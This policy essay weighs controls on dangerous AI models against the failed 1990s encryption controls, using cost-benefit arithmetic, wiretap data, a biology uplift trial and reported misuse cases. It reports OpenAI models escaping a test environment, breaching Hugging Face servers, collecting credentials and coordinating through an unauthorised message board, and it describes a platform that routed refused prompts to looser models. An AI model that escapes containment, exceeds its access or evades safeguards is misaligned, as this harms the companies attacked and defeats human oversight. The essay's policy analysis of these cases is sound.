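Most of the public debate is about whether AI can cause mass harm. But the encryption controls failed because they did little to stop the people who worried the government most. A terrorist could get PGP in 1995 despite the export rules. If dangerous AI models are just as easy to get, controls on them won't prevent a catastrophe, however terrible it would be.

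### Estimating the benefit of a delay

A control that delays the spread of a dangerous ability has a benefit of roughly:

benefit = yearly expected loss × share prevented × years of delay

The yearly expected loss is the chance of a disaster in a given year multiplied by the damage it would do. The share prevented is the fraction of that loss the control prevents while it is in force.

Suppose that a freely available model would create a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion a year. If a control prevents half of it for four months, about the average lag of open models, the benefit is:

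$10 billion × 0.5 × 1/3 ≈ $1.7 billion

These figures are invented, and nobody has reliable ones. They are useful for seeing what happens when one of them changes:

| Case | Yearly expected loss | Share prevented | Delay | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $10 billion | 50% | 4 months | $1.7 billion |
| Disaster ten times as costly | $100 billion | 50% | 4 months | $17 billion |
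| Same costlier disaster, but most attackers find a substitute | $100 billion | 1% | 4 months | $330 million |
| Starting figures with a longer delay | $10 billion | 50% | 3 years | $15 billion |

A more severe disaster raises the expected loss but doesn't change the share that a control prevents or the delay it causes. In the third case the disaster causes ten times the loss of the first, yet the control is worth only a fifth as much because it stops hardly anyone.

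If the control costs $1 billion over the four months, it must lower the yearly chance of the trillion-dollar disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points to be worth having. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of something that has never happened. The case for a control therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about what models can do and how attackers would get them.

### What officials predicted about encryption

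Louis Freeh, who directed the FBI for most of the 1990s, also warned of catastrophe. He told Congress that drug cartels, terrorists and kidnappers would use telephones "with impunity" (Freeh 1995, *Excerpts from Congressional Testimony of FBI Director Louis Freeh*). He later said that strong encryption without key recovery would "devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism" (Freeh 1997, *Statement of Louis J. Freeh*). His evidence for these warnings was limited, as encryption had frustrated only 5 of the FBI's wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996.

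Denning and Baugh asked investigators about their cases in the same year. A few had failed because of encryption, but in most the police found the key on a disk, guessed the password, persuaded the suspect to hand it over or used other evidence. Breaking the encryption sometimes took months or years and, in a few cases, cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Denning and Baugh expected the problem to grow quickly once ordinary products included strong encryption, because many criminals would use whatever came with their computers.

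Congress required the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to count, from 2001, how often police encountered encryption on wiretaps and how often it kept them from reading the messages. Encryption never stopped them in the first year, and the office's *Wiretap Report 2012* lists the first four cases in which it did. Such cases had become far more common by 2020 (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2021), and the *Wiretap Report 2025* confirms the increase.

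| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Encryption encountered | Police could not read the messages | Unreadable, as share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,491 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 2010 | 3,194 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2012 | 3,395 | 22, including 7 from earlier years | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The true share for 2025 is probably higher, because prosecutors filed no report on 329 of that year's wiretaps.

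After the 2010 figures came out, Blaze argued that the warnings of the 1990s had not come true because investigators adapt. When mobile phones began to encrypt calls over the air, the police tapped them inside the telephone company instead. In a 2001 case, FBI agents secretly recorded a suspected mobster's keystrokes to get the password for his PGP files. Blaze expected technology to remain "increasingly on the side of the eavesdropper", but for wiretaps that forecast also proved inaccurate.

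Freeh was therefore wrong about access to messages for more than a decade, and then partly right. He seems to have been wrong about the consequences. Wiretaps led to 5,633 arrests in 2025, up from 3,743 in 2012, when there were almost twice as many wiretaps. But the police may have stopped asking for wiretaps they expected to be useless, and these counts leave out national-security cases and seized computers. The Register (2000) reported Freeh's claim that encrypted files had defeated the FBI in 53 cases in 1999.

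Critics of AI controls can fairly point out that officials have raised this kind of alarm before. That record is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it is of little use in judging whether a model can help someone make a weapon. It also shows that a warning can be premature without being baseless, so a year without an AI catastrophe is only weak evidence that the warnings are baseless.

The record is more damaging to the claim that controls would have helped. Freeh conceded that key recovery would not keep every criminal, spy and terrorist from using other encryption, but he hoped it would become the standard that most people used. If Denning and Baugh were right about criminals' habits, such a standard might have caught many careless criminals, but a careful terrorist would have avoided it. Key recovery would therefore have been least effective against the people who could do the most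 harm.

With AI, careless or unskilled people may be part of the catastrophic threat. Someone who does not know how to make a weapon may also not know how to get around a control. A filter that stops only beginners could therefore be valuable if a model would otherwise make them dangerous.

### Can AI help a beginner make a biological weapon?

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment on this question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

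Over eight weeks the participants worked on their own on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) did so.

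Few people finished, so the result is very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or raised it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

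Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people in the AI group than in the other group reached the step, and 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models gave their worst advice on assembling DNA, often recommending the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

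The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up and supply. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and newer models are more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's two funders, though neither funder had authority over the design.

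The evidence on newer models comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. It called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty".

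Outsiders will find these judgements hard to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that the assessment depends on labour-intensive evaluations by people, and that the newest automated test it knows of for CB-2 dates from May. Anthropic has reason to find its models safe because it wants to sell them, but it may also gain from describing them as powerful because it favours regulation. The trial by Hong and colleagues is another reason for caution, because models that did very well on written biology tests gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory.

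Anthropic has also published cases of misuse, though the people involved were working scientists, not beginners. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity, and couldn't tell whether anyone intended harm. One of the five cases the report describes was a grant application, linked to a military research institute, for work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system.

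Blocking a request prevents harm only if no other available model will answer it. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes a request that Anthropic's classifier blocked. The request had come through an intermediary platform that automatically passed prompts Claude refused to models with looser safeguards. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back under new identities.

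In another case the safeguards seem to have made a difference. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu, including how the virus adapts to mammals. The classifiers kept the researcher from using Anthropic's most capable models, and the company thinks its weaker models gave only limited help.

Violent groups are using AI as well. University of Cambridge research, reported by The Irish Times, found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for purposes that included designing explosive devices. This is serious, but far less harmful than a pandemic would be. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise. The worry is that AI could supply that expertise,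 though no attack so far shows that it has.

A rule based on training compute could also miss the relevant models. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes research by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models trained on genomes helped design 16 working viruses that attack bacteria, not people. The article notes that in biology a fairly small model trained on specialised data can do such work, whereas a limit of 10²⁶ operations covers only the largest general-purpose models.

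### What AI can do in cyberattacks

The evidence of dangerous ability is stronger for cyberattacks, because evaluators can let a model attempt the whole attack on test computers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart used a simulated, undefended company network to assess Kimi K3, and the leading American models got through most of it. Both evaluators are government bodies that don't sell the models.

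The developers report similar progress. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far better than its earlier model Claude Opus 4.8 at writing code to exploit software flaws. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest risk level for cyber abilities in the company's safety framework. The announcement is more credible because a company has little to gain commercially from the restrictions that come with such a label, but OpenAI both set the threshold and judged that the model had reached it.

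A model's ability to break into computers doesn't by itself make a catastrophe likely. Companies can restore data from backups and repair flaws once they know about them, and the same models can help them find flaws before attackers do. An attack that shut down power or hospital systems across a country could still kill people. The expected yearly loss therefore depends as much on how well organisations protect such systems as on what a model can do.

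### The Hugging Face breach

When Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI system had broken into its servers, it didn't yet know that the system was OpenAI's. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets, which let the system run code on one of the company's machines. The system then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached some internal data, but the company found no sign that it had tampered with the public models.

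Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It later brought in two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and another that OpenAI described as "even more capable". According to Stout, they escaped from their test environment by combining several flaws that the software's makers didn't know about or hadn't yet fixed. The Irish Times says a later report found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had worked together on the attack through an unauthorised message board.

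Supporters of controls can point out that a model attacked a real company during a test, without any criminal choosing the target. Even careful staff with lawful aims may therefore be unable to contain the most capable systems. Encryption software such as PGP never posed this danger.

Opponents of controls can point to the investigation, in which commercial models refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours instead of the usual days. Using this model also kept the stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems during the analysis. A ban on Chinese open-weight models would have deprived the company of this tool without stopping the attacker.

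Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. Advance approval to use a hosted model with fewer filters could also have helped, though Hugging Face would then have had to send the attacker's data to another company.

Most of the controls proposed for AI would not have prevented the breach, because the models were still under their developer's control, or were supposed to be. They didn't reach Hugging Face through an export, an open-weight release or a customer using a false name. The incident is good evidence for rules on how developers isolate and monitor their own tests, but much weaker evidence for limits on who may download or use a finished model.

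### How much harm does a model add?

The yearly expected loss in the formula should include only the marginal risk, because a control can't prevent harm that people could cause anyway. Early sceptics argued that chatbots only repeated what a search engine could find. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio told Transformer that getting all the information put together in one answer is starkly different from trying, probably unsuccessfully, to find the pieces yourself.

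A little arithmetic shows what this difference is worth. If a model makes each attempt r times as likely to succeed, the share of successes that depend on the model is:

1 − 1/r

For r = 1.42, the central estimate of Hong and colleagues, a control that took the model away from every attacker would prevent at most about 30 percent of successes. For r = 2.62, the top of their range, the limit is 62 percent. Both figures assume that the number of attempts stays the same. If AI also encouraged people to try who would otherwise have given up, the shares would be higher. The trial measured ordinary laboratory tasks, not attacks, so these figures are illustrations rather than estimates of the danger.

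The estimated risk of a release also depends on the baseline. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 10 percent over the one before, each seems to add little, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. A regulator who compared each new model only with the latest open model might approve all ten. Comparing each model with a world without AI would overstate what a ban could achieve, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models. It makes more sense to judge a single release against what is already available, and a policy for several years against where the whole series of releases is likely to lead.

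Restrictions may also send people to other tools, as Gomes warns. He cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Those employees were probably trying to save time, not to hurt anyone, but the survey shows how poorly a ban works even where an employer can dismiss people for breaking it.

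### Defenders and concentrated power

A control can increase harm if it weakens defenders more than attackers. Suppose that it takes a hacking tool away from 20 percent of attackers, but also leaves defenders so much weaker that the remaining attackers succeed 30 percent more often. Successful attacks then change by a factor of:

0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

Successful attacks have risen by 4 percent, so the share prevented is negative. Blaze thinks this happened in the 1990s, when the policy against encryption gave criminals a head start over the people securing the internet.

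Stout makes a similar case for open models. Billions of devices need protection from fraud and intrusion, and most of their owners won't pay $200 a month for a frontier model. He notes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the automated security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source for similar reasons. His argument is persuasive for software, where a defender can repair a flaw as soon as a model finds it, but less so for biology, where a weapon could spread faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine.

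Controls would still keep some useful information from biologists. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. The leading American developers therefore let vetted researchers use abilities that are withheld from the public. This keeps some of the benefit, but it lets a few companies decide who counts as a legitimate scientist.

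Van Valkenburgh and colleagues object to that kind of power. They accept that open AI will help criminals, but argue that "concentrated power is even more dangerous than a handful of criminal syndicates", and that governments should punish harmful conduct instead of controlling everybody's tools. The comparison makes their case look easier than it is, since a pandemic could do more damage than any criminal syndicate has. But a government or company with sole control of very powerful AI could also do enormous and lasting harm. Catastrophe is possible with or without controls, so the size of one possible catastrophe can't settle the argument.

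It helps to choose controls that give less power to whoever runs them. RAND researchers quoted in Hindustan Times think no single safeguard can stop someone from trying to use AI to make a weapon, so they recommend restricting access, screening orders for the ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Screening orders works whichever model the buyer used, and doesn't require anyone to monitor what people ask an AI.

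### Releases that nobody can undo

A government can later lift a delay on a harmless open-weight model, but nobody can recall a dangerous one once it is released. This favours waiting when a short wait would reveal something important. Suppose an untested model would bring benefits worth $1 billion a month but has a one in 200 chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss from releasing it is $5 billion. If a one-month test would reliably reveal the danger, waiting costs $1 billion and avoids an expected loss of $5 billion. A second month of delay costs another $1 billion and saves nothing unless there is more to learn. Irreversibility is therefore a much better argument for testing before release than for a permanent ban.

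Some people object to any calculation of this kind because even a single failure could be unacceptable. A society can't average its losses over many pandemics as an insurer does over many car accidents, so it may reasonably give up more than the expected loss to avoid ruin. But a control still has to lower the chance of catastrophe by enough to matter. If any chance of catastrophe justified any control, governments would also have to ban biology textbooks and much of medical research.

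A short delay by itself barely lowers the long-run chance of catastrophe. With a 1 percent risk each year, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 39.5 percent, and halving the risk for the first four months lowers it only to 39.4 percent. The delay is more useful if people are meanwhile building a defence that will remove most of the danger. If the defence will be ready in two years, halving the risk for four months prevents about a twelfth of the harm expected before then.

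Some governments have begun to pay for such defences. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. The lab is meant to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.
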